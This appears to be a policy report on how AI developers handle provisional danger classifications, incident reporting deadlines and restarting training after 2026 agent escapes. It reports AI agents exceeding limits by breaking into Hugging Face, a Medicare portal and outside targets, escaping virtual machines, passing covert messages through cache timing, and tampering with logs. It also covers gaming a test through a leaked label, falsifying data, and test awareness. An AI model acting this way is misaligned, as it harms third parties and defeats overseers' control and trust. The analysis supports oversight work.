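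OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1. The evidence was far stronger than in August but still required judgement. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database to run its own code on the server. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have argued for High, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

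### What the provisional label changed

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Same day | Same day | 27 days later |
| Public use | Filters on biological weapons, with exemptions for vetted users | More refusals and monitoring in biology | Advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group first |
| Inside the company | Stricter control of model weights | Less affected, since High applies mainly at release | Work paused if it broke the new rules; all tool use monitored |
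| Did testing settle the question? | Not by 2026 | Not by September 2026, for later models | Yes, after 25 days |

For Claude Opus 4, the most visible change was a set of classifiers that read users' prompts and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, initially only material about biological weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access to the model's weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the secure systems, which slows theft because the weights are a very large file.

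The label had a much greater effect on Astra because the Critical level also covers development. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened access to them. New versions had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold because staff had not yet moved them to systems that met the new standard. (The company was also pausing other training that summer because of the Hugging Face break-in.)

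Customers noticed the difference too. According to OpenAI, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw in its normal configuration, but 92% with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

A provisional classification can also help a developer release a model. Anthropic released Opus 4 without establishing whether it was over the threshold, because the protections were good enough either way. That is reasonable if the protections work, but the developer then has to show that they do, rather than that the model is below the threshold. If the safeguards are weak, treating the model as dangerous does little except let the developer stop testing.

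### How repeated testing multiplies errors

A nervous developer may respond to a surprise by running more and more tests. Each one is another chance of a false alarm, which in this setting means concluding that a harmless model might be over a threshold. If every test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests is:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%**

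If the rate is 0.5% for each test, the total falls to about 5%.

The false-alarm rate rises more slowly if staff keep adding results to the same test and check the total as they go, because successive totals share most of their data and tend to be wrong together. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that ten such checks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. That is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests, but still nearly four times the intended rate.

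Medical researchers face this problem when they check a trial before it has finished. They want to stop early if a drug clearly works, but a lucky run of patients can make a useless drug look effective. In a group-sequential design, they plan several checks and divide a fixed overall false-positive rate among them. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every check use the same strict standard. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the standard start extremely strict and relax as data accumulate. The table gives the p-value needed to stop at each of five checks when the overall false-positive rate is held at 5%.

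| Check | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early. With O'Brien and Fleming's, stopping is almost impossible at first, but the evidence required at the end is only slightly stronger than in an ordinary trial.

In a drug trial, the error budget mainly limits the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. The equivalent mistake for an AI developer is to clear a dangerous model because of a lucky result. If staff under pressure to launch retest a dangerous model ten times, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will clear it. So the developer should apply the strict budget to clearing a model and tolerate more false alarms. Under O'Brien and Fleming's schedule, a quick first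 look could hardly ever clear a model, but the full body of evidence still could.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance a model is over a threshold, that missing this would do 500 units of harm, and that a false alarm would do 10 units of harm through delay and needless restrictions. A sensitive screen of ten tests catches 95% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 40% of harmless ones, so its mistakes do 6.1 units of harm on average. A stricter screen cuts false alarms to 5% but catches only 80% of dangerous models, and its mistakes do 10.45 units of harm on average. The sensitive screen is therefore better, even though it produces eight times as many false alarms. If a false alarm did 40 units of harm instead of 10, the stricter screen would be better, so the case for the sensitive screen depends on limiting the harm done by provisional protections.

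Surprises rarely coincide with planned checks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to divide the allowed false-positive rate among checks as evidence accumulates, so that researchers need not fix the number or dates of the checks in advance. Their method assumes that the results so far don't influence when researchers check, but odd scores trigger many unscheduled reviews. The simplest remedy is to use the odd score as a reason to restrict the model, then base the final decision on fresh tests. OpenAI's new set of V8 flaws partly served as a fresh test.

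None of these designs corrects a fault that all the tests share, such as poor prompts.

### Emergency permission and emergency restriction

Other fields also have a fast route alongside a slow one. During a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorisation for a medicine it has not approved. Approval normally requires substantial evidence that the medicine works, but an emergency authorisation requires only that it may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative.

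The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine this way on December 11, 2020, after a trial with about 44,000 participants, and gave full approval in August 2021. Like provisional classification, the emergency decision did not replace the full assessment. But the FDA sped up permission, whereas the AI developers sped up restriction, so mistakes have opposite effects. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation 11 weeks later, when it no longer believed the drug was likely to work. Patients took the drug in the meantime. If OpenAI had been wrong about Astra in August, the mistake would have delayed some research and inconvenienced some customers.

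The FDA's closest counterpart to the Astra decision is the April 2021 pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. The agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the pause after reports of six cases of a rare clotting disorder, when Americans had received almost seven million doses. Vaccinations resumed ten days later, with a warning added. The FDA needed much less evidence to recommend the pause than to authorize the vaccine, for which it had wanted a trial with tens of thousands of people.

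In IT departments, a change advisory board typically reviews changes to important systems at regular meetings. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, describes a smaller emergency board that can meet immediately, for example to approve a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The emergency board may accept less testing beforehand, but staff complete the records and review the change afterwards.

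AI developers could copy two features of this arrangement. The organisation chooses the small group in advance, and managers can count the emergency changes. If a department sends a third of its changes through the emergency board, its ordinary process probably has a problem. The comparison has a weakness, because an emergency change can loosen security as well as tighten it. A board used to approving quick repairs could just as quickly approve removing a safeguard that annoys customers.

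### Can a fast review ever loosen protections?

The asymmetry suggests a rule that a fast review should be allowed to tighten a model's protections but not to loosen them. OpenAI broadly followed this rule with Astra, restricting the model overnight and releasing it only after a much longer evaluation. The rule is a good default, but it works poorly in a few situations.

Sometimes an apparent capability jump is just a testing error. If a model's hacking score tripled because the answers had leaked into the instructions, keeping the model under stricter protections until a month-long evaluation ends would be pointless. The score no longer gives the developer a reason to doubt its last full assessment, so it can safely return to the protections that assessment supported, but it should not go below them. The developer must first be sure about the leak, because developers may be tempted to blame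 a broken test for any unwelcome score.

Defenders may need more access quickly. For example, if attackers are exploiting a new flaw in hospital software, a security team might need Astra to reproduce the attack so the team can write a fix. The model's standard protections will usually block the request, so loosening them for that team would protect people. A developer can allow this access without breaking the rule if it decides beforehand, in a full review, which organisations qualify and what they may do. During the emergency, staff would check only that the team is on the list. OpenAI's vetted access works roughly like this, though getting onto the list takes time.

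Tightening safeguards can also do damage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to help its software recognise new attacks, without first releasing it to a few customers. The update was faulty and, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it in under 80 minutes. An AI developer that improvises a new filter overnight runs a similar risk, since the filter might block emergency doctors asking about poisons. Protections that the developer has already built and tested for the higher threshold are much safer to switch on quickly, which is another reason to prepare them early, as Anthropic did.

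The rule works best when staff can quickly add existing protections and, if the alarm was plainly false, quickly return to the last level of protection that a full assessment supported. Any looser level needs another full assessment, unless an earlier one already approved it for named users.

### What haste has cost so far

Press reports from 2024 and 2025 described developers shortening their tests to meet launch dates. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch was stressful. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days for tests that once took months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

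That same month, an OpenAI employee boasted online about the quickest update yet to the main GPT-4o model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that days later the company withdrew recent updates because the model had become excessively flattering. Speed was only part of the cause, since OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had given more weight to good test scores and favourable reactions from users. A longer test wouldn't have helped if the company had discounted its results in the same way.

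These accounts give good reason to believe that testers felt rushed. Many rely on anonymous sources, and none establishes that a shortened test missed a catastrophic capability. They also describe practices that companies have since changed.

The evidence from 2026 is better because the testers describe their own limits. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, and had fast access that included the model's reasoning for only two of them. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked in about half of all samples that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

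The UK's AI Security Institute also reported having limited time. It measured several abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring but did not complete the tests in which the model would act as an agent, so it was less sure how Astra could evade monitors in practice. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its own alignment tests and on safeguards that included monitoring.

Even so, the institute's short test found behaviour that OpenAI's own test had not. In OpenAI's test, which was based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked a system outside its task. In the institute's simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet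 access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would behave in a real one. The result is still a strong argument against letting a developer clear a model with a few tests it designed itself.

OpenAI also revised the Astra system card after publishing it. Six days after the release, it added more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Two weeks later it corrected some health scores from a misconfigured test. Such mistakes also happen without haste, and neither change affected the cybersecurity classification. But readers who made decisions in the first week had less information about the tests than those who waited.

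More computing power can shorten some of this work, though not experiments with human novices. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI processor. That would take about four days on 2,000 of them. Reading transcripts is harder to speed up, and it can reveal faults that don't show up in scores. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. By reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some early versions of Astra had learned the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

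A developer that needs answers quickly could therefore run the automated work in parallel from the first day and protect people's time for reading, interpreting and experimenting. Astra's 25 days look adequate for the finding that it was Critical, since the testers had working attacks to examine, but short for some of the reassuring findings about its behaviour, which depended on testers not seeing anything concerning.

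### When "cannot rule out" never ends

One fair objection is that a provisional classification may never end. The biology cases support it. OpenAI was still applying a precautionary label more than a year after ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's tests had become so easy that they could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in its models. Once tests can't do that, the same doubt applies to every later model, and the label reflects the limits of the tests at least as much as the abilities of the model.

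Permanent doubt about a model's capabilities has drawbacks, and testers can measure some of them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's protected version refused 83% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99%, which means it blocked almost one in 20 in SecureBio's test, compared with one in 100 before. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for protection against a pandemic, but a developer should make that choice deliberately, not keep blocking harmless requests because nobody has finished the evaluation.

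Developers might also use the provisional label when it suits them. In an online discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The distinction could matter because Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. If Opus 4 had only provisional status, the company could argue that the promise wasn't due yet. People disagreed about whether Anthropic had already met the promise, but a developer can avoid any promise that depends on a model "reaching" a level if it can apply that level's protections without declaring that the model has reached it.

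Anthropic handled doubt differently when assessing whether a model could automate AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required, but it didn't provisionally classify the model as over the threshold. The report was a sensible precaution, but an outsider can't tell how much doubt Anthropic would need before saying that it cannot rule out a model having crossed the threshold.

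Developers could reduce both problems by adopting three suggested rules before they test, though no developer is known to follow all of them. Staff would write down which results would lead to a provisional classification and which would end it. They would publish the results of every screen, including those that cleared a model, so that outsiders could check whether similar scores led to similar decisions. Promises tied to a threshold would apply in full to a provisionally classified model, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling the classification provisional.

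Each provisional classification would also have a deadline, perhaps 90 days. An emergency authorisation in medicine lapses when the emergency declaration behind it ends, but a provisional AI classification should become official at its deadline if the developer hasn't ruled out that the model crosses the threshold. The developer could still reverse that later with a full evaluation, but it would no longer gain anything by leaving the question open.

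## Telling governments, affected parties and other developers

People outside the company may need to know what a model has done before evaluators finish assessing its capabilities. Once told, a victim can change its passwords, look for anything an agent left behind and decide whether to warn its own customers. Hugging Face, for instance, would have struggled to learn from its own logs that OpenAI's agents had stored some of its credentials elsewhere.

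Other developers need to know how an event happened so they can look for the same thing in their own records. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude had internet access and found its three break-ins, about one in every 47,000. A general check of a few thousand transcripts would probably have missed all three.

Governments can warn possible victims whom the developer hasn't identified and use legal powers that companies lack. They can also notice when several companies have had the same accident. Google has confirmed a report that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in 2026, so at least three developers had a similar problem that year.

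The affected parties are sometimes ordinary users. In September, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which images that users had given ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites. Those users were unlikely to discover this themselves.

### The legal deadlines

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve actual harm:

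- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

The fourth applies even if no one is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

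New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four categories but set much shorter deadlines.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the *Code of Practice* gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

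| Rule | Triggering event | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same four categories | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
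| Illinois, SB 315 | Same four categories | Developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | No fixed moment | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU *Code of Practice* | Serious incident | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | Same as Article 55 | Yes, for companies that signed |

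All three state laws also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Illinois Act delays the duty to publish a safety framework and the outside audits until 2028, but its section on incident reporting has no such delay. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), can be read as saying that incident reporting also starts in 2028.

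The state definitions are narrow enough to exclude most of what happened in 2026. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and no account suggests damage near $1 billion. The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer and tamper with logs come closest to the fourth category. The exception for tests of deception might not apply, because OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, but the company could still argue that the behaviour didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never hear of it.

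California also lets the public report critical safety incidents, which partly guards against developers failing to report them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where anyone can submit a report confidentially, so a victim or an outside researcher could report an incident that the developer had dismissed.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. Other laws may, for example if an agent has taken personal data. But a company could comply fully with SB 53 while the owner of the damaged system knew nothing about the incident. Only the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 recommend telling victims.

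### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI agents breached a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They reached public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident publicly later in September.

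Of the 84 days, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 to notice the breach and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell anyone in Australia, depending on the day in August when it found out. In July, by contrast, the company had contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the stolen credentials.

The table shows the last day a report would have been allowed under each legal time limit if that limit had applied and had started when OpenAI became aware.

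| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on August 1 | If OpenAI learned on August 31 | Was September 10 in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | August 4 | September 3 | No |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | August 6 | September 5 | No |
| 15 days (California) | August 16 | September 15 | Only if OpenAI learned on or after August 26 |

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by at least a week and perhaps by more than a month. Australia would still have waited between 47 and 77 days, because the deadline would have started only when the developer became aware. Only better monitoring or an earlier search of old records could have made the developer aware sooner.

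The state reporting deadlines would probably never have started running, because the breach isn't known to have injured anyone and two of the laws weren't yet in force. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. California may forward reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments aren't on the list. New York's office will be able to send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include foreign ones.

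Lawmakers could start the clock on a reporting deadline when a developer should have noticed an event, so that the deadline covers part of the delay before the developer notices it. American health privacy rules give a hospital at most 60 days to tell patients about a data breach, counted from the day the hospital knew about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to read their alerts promptly.

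It could also discourage them from searching old records. A company that looked back and found a four-month-old break-in might already have missed the deadline, but it would have nothing to report if it never looked. A sensible version would count the deadline from the date of discovery for anything a developer finds in a voluntary search, and apply the stricter rule only to alerts that staff had received and ignored.

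### Sharing between developers

Reports to a regulator do little to help other developers, at least at first. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. All three states will publish annual summaries, but New York's first is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later, and both will be anonymised. An engineer checking whether her own agents could get out through the same gap needs the details within days.

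The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel for sharing information about AI risks. It presented its approach at a workshop in May 2026, in slides available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Developers use the channel to tell each other about exploitable weaknesses, such as a new jailbreak; threats to the models themselves, such as a technique for stealing or manipulating them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

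The Forum keeps this exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually within a fixed time. It takes no part in mandatory reports, and it warns against rules under which sharing information would accidentally create a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, because if an engineer's message to a rival's security team could trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, the company's lawyers would want to read it first, which would delay it.

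Control incidents don't fit neatly into the three categories. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, nobody was attacking a model. Other developers could have learned something about the agents' capabilities, but they also needed to know how the agents had reached the internet and what traces to look for. A fourth category for an agent's own unauthorised actions, with enough technical detail for other developers to search for traces of them, would fill the gap.

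Companies outside a private channel, including small developers and those in countries whose firms don't take part, may run the same faulty test software without hearing about the problem. Members are also competitors, so each has a reason to share an outsider's jailbreak more readily than its own embarrassing accident. Outsiders can't see what passes through the channel, so they can't easily judge how often members share such accidents anyway.

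### When an event should go beyond one country

An incident can begin in a data centre in one country and cause harm in another, as the Medicare case did. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when governments should act together, and tests them on ten cases. It classifies each case as "escalate" if countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, or "discard" if no international response is necessary.

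An assessor goes through the criteria in order and escalates a case at once if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has taken a model's weights, or the developer has lost control of a model. Otherwise, the assessor escalates it if the harm is at least Level 4 on a five-level scale and containing it requires action by more than one country. Lesser cases can still lead to an alert. Gomez and colleagues immediately classed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 as "escalate". They finished their work before the Medicare case became public, so the assessment below is only an illustration.

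| Criterion | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes, AI agents accessed the files |
| 2. Is it outside the scope, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Does it call for immediate escalation? | Possibly, as a loss of developer control |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Probably, since OpenAI agents also reached Hugging Face and US government websites |
| 5. How severe is the harm? | Apparently well below Level 4 |
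| 6. Does containing it take more than one country? | Yes, to a degree, because the agents and the portal were in different countries' hands |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm with effects elsewhere? | None known |
| 8. Is it a near miss that reveals a wider problem? | Yes, since agents could reach other governments' systems the same way |

The result depends on the third criterion. The case escalates immediately if agents entering a foreign government's system counts as a loss of developer control; otherwise, its low severity keeps it at "alert". Either way, Australia should have heard about it as soon as OpenAI knew.

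"Loss of control" needs a more precise definition before anyone could apply it under pressure. On a broad reading, the September incident in which an agent asked an outside chatbot for the capital of France would also require an international response. The definition could cover only cases in which an agent gains access to someone else's private systems or keeps acting after an order to stop.

Some events should be escalated before anyone has confirmed harm, mainly because developers often can't see the harm. A company may know that thieves have copied its model's weights but not what they do with them. The World Health Organization already requires governments to notify it of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether the disease spreads. Under California's law, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been injured, by which time the best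 chance to intervene may have passed. The EU Code is better here because it counts stolen weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the two groups who could judge the danger each have half the information. The developer sees the theft, and police or hospitals see the consequences. Intelligence agencies and journalists have also found some state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any company's systems. Governments would therefore need to send warnings to developers as well as receive them.

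The trial has weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and assessed them themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They also seem to have departed from the criteria in one case, in which users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case for its combined severity, although they report that it didn't reach Level 4 in any single category of harm. Escalation may well have been right, but it depended partly on the assessors' judgement when the criteria were supposed to decide it.

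OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI had not caused the attack, which makes sense for a framework about international coordination. But a developer also needs a rule for dangers it happens to learn about, and the 24-hour duty in the state laws wouldn't provide one, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

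### Speed against accuracy

Developers have three respectable reasons for waiting before they tell anyone.

Early reports may blame the wrong party, and wrongly naming a foreign government or a rival's model could do lasting damage. Hugging Face avoided this risk in July by naming no company in its announcement. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic warned the affected organisations well before it publicly blamed anyone. Victims could protect themselves without knowing who was behind the attack, so uncertainty about the attacker is a poor reason to delay a warning.

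Legal exposure is harder to avoid, because a report is a written record that a victim's lawyers may later try to obtain, and it may contain mistakes made in a hurry. New York's law reduces this risk in two ways. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A large developer that reports an incident can also still argue that somebody else was responsible. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an attempt to soften the threat of liability.

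The penalties for failing to report are small by comparison. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for the first failure and up to $3 million for each later one. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that feared a large lawsuit might find it cheaper to risk the fine than to report.

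The third reason is that a notice can help attackers. If OpenAI had published the details of the flaw in its supplier's software before the supplier fixed it, other intruders could have exploited the flaw. Developers can avoid this by giving the technical details privately to those who can act on them and publishing them after the repair. The states' confidentiality rules make it safer to report such details, but they also keep the details from other developers who might need them.

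The Frontier Model Forum adds that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, which is a good argument about a final report but a weak one about a first notice. California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Once staff have decided that an incident qualifies, they could fill this in within an hour, so 15 days is generous. The decision may take longer, so New York and Illinois were right to count the deadline from when a developer has a reasonable belief that a qualifying incident has occurred, which can be well before its investigation is complete.

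### Reporting in stages

The usual way to reconcile speed with accuracy is to send a short first notice and a fuller account later. The EU Code has the most complete version of this process. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories follow the first report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then have 60 days to deliver a final report. Their reports should cover the sequence of events, the harm, the model's role in it, the root cause and any corrective action.

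A first notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, could have included the date of the access, the network addresses the agents used, the files identified so far and an engineer's phone number. It could also have listed what OpenAI didn't yet know, such as whether the agents had kept copies of the files. The agency could then have checked its own logs while OpenAI continued to investigate.

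Staged reports work less well when the second stage is optional. Under all three state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. A company could therefore send four vague lines within 72 hours and never correct them, leaving any early mistake in the state's records and perhaps in its annual summary. Requiring an update after 30 days, even if there were no new findings, would fix this with little extra work.

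Reporting also takes time from people still handling the emergency. From January 2027, a developer could have to report a serious incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and slightly different contents, and also notify the victims. New York and Illinois allow a federal report to replace their own if the federal government adopts an equivalent rule. Until then, a developer could prepare one form that satisfies all four and assign the reporting to someone who isn't involved in containment.

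Too many notices can also overwhelm recipients. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, most of which had not yet caused harm in the outside world. If 1% of 20,000 incidents involved someone else's systems, the companies would send 200 first notices, each followed by updates. Regulators could accept reports of minor events in monthly batches, which would also help them see patterns, and reserve immediate notices for events that are ongoing or that someone outside the company needs to act on.

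Finally, a fast notice has to reach the right person. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts for officials' inquiries. None of the three state laws creates a similar list of people for developers to contact, so a developer that discovers at midnight that its agent is in a foreign health agency's files may first have to find out whom to call.

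## Restarting work and revising the framework

After the warnings are sent, the developer has to decide when the stopped system can run again. By then researchers have been waiting for days or weeks, and the fault may still be there, as it was when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July.

A restart condition is a requirement that must be met before work resumes. A developer that writes one only after work has stopped has a conflict of interest, because the people writing it are often the ones waiting to resume work.

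### The restarts of August and October 2026

OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. On August 18, OpenAI had said that before resuming it, the company would do smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It didn't say what results would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence on August 28 was strong or just the best that staff had after 39 days.

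Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, sounded stricter. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports her as saying that staff could not proceed with their jobs until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. That puts safety ahead of the timetable, but OpenAI wrote the requirements during the pause.

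The September 20 escape came 23 days after that restart. It happened through a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI hasn't said whether the escape happened in the run that restarted in August.

When OpenAI restarted work on October 1, it relied less on the models' good behaviour because it had cut them off from the live internet. A developer needs much less evidence to remove a connection than to show that it is safe. Agents still need web pages to practise on, so the company built an "offline world" of stored pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

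After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its models attack the environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found flaws giving limited internet access in almost every one of those services. Agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

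The new restriction has no clear end. OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it didn't describe those safeguards, according to Engadget. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

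Anthropic restarted its higher-risk training in stages after a pause of several weeks. Staging limits how much training is running if a repair turns out to be faulty. A developer could combine it with OpenAI's offline training, which limits how far a model can get. Anthropic has also set a date and a condition for starting its next model, though the condition is as vague as OpenAI's in August. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

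A quiet week or two after a restart is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose escapes happen on average once every 23 days, the gap between OpenAI's August restart and its September escape. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 65% chance of seeing no escape in the next ten days. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 69 days. Deliberately attacking the repaired system can provide evidence much faster.

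### A safety case as a restart condition

On September 28, three days before the October restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

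Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases have a long history in such industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

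A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to test. "This training run is safe" is too vague. The table shows a more useful claim, with invented details, and the steps from that claim to approval.

| Part of the case | Illustration for one training run |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 30 days, no agent in this run can reach the live internet, and if one does, the run stops within an hour |
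| Evidence | The company's strongest models attack the environment for a week and fail to get out; staff time ten unannounced stops |
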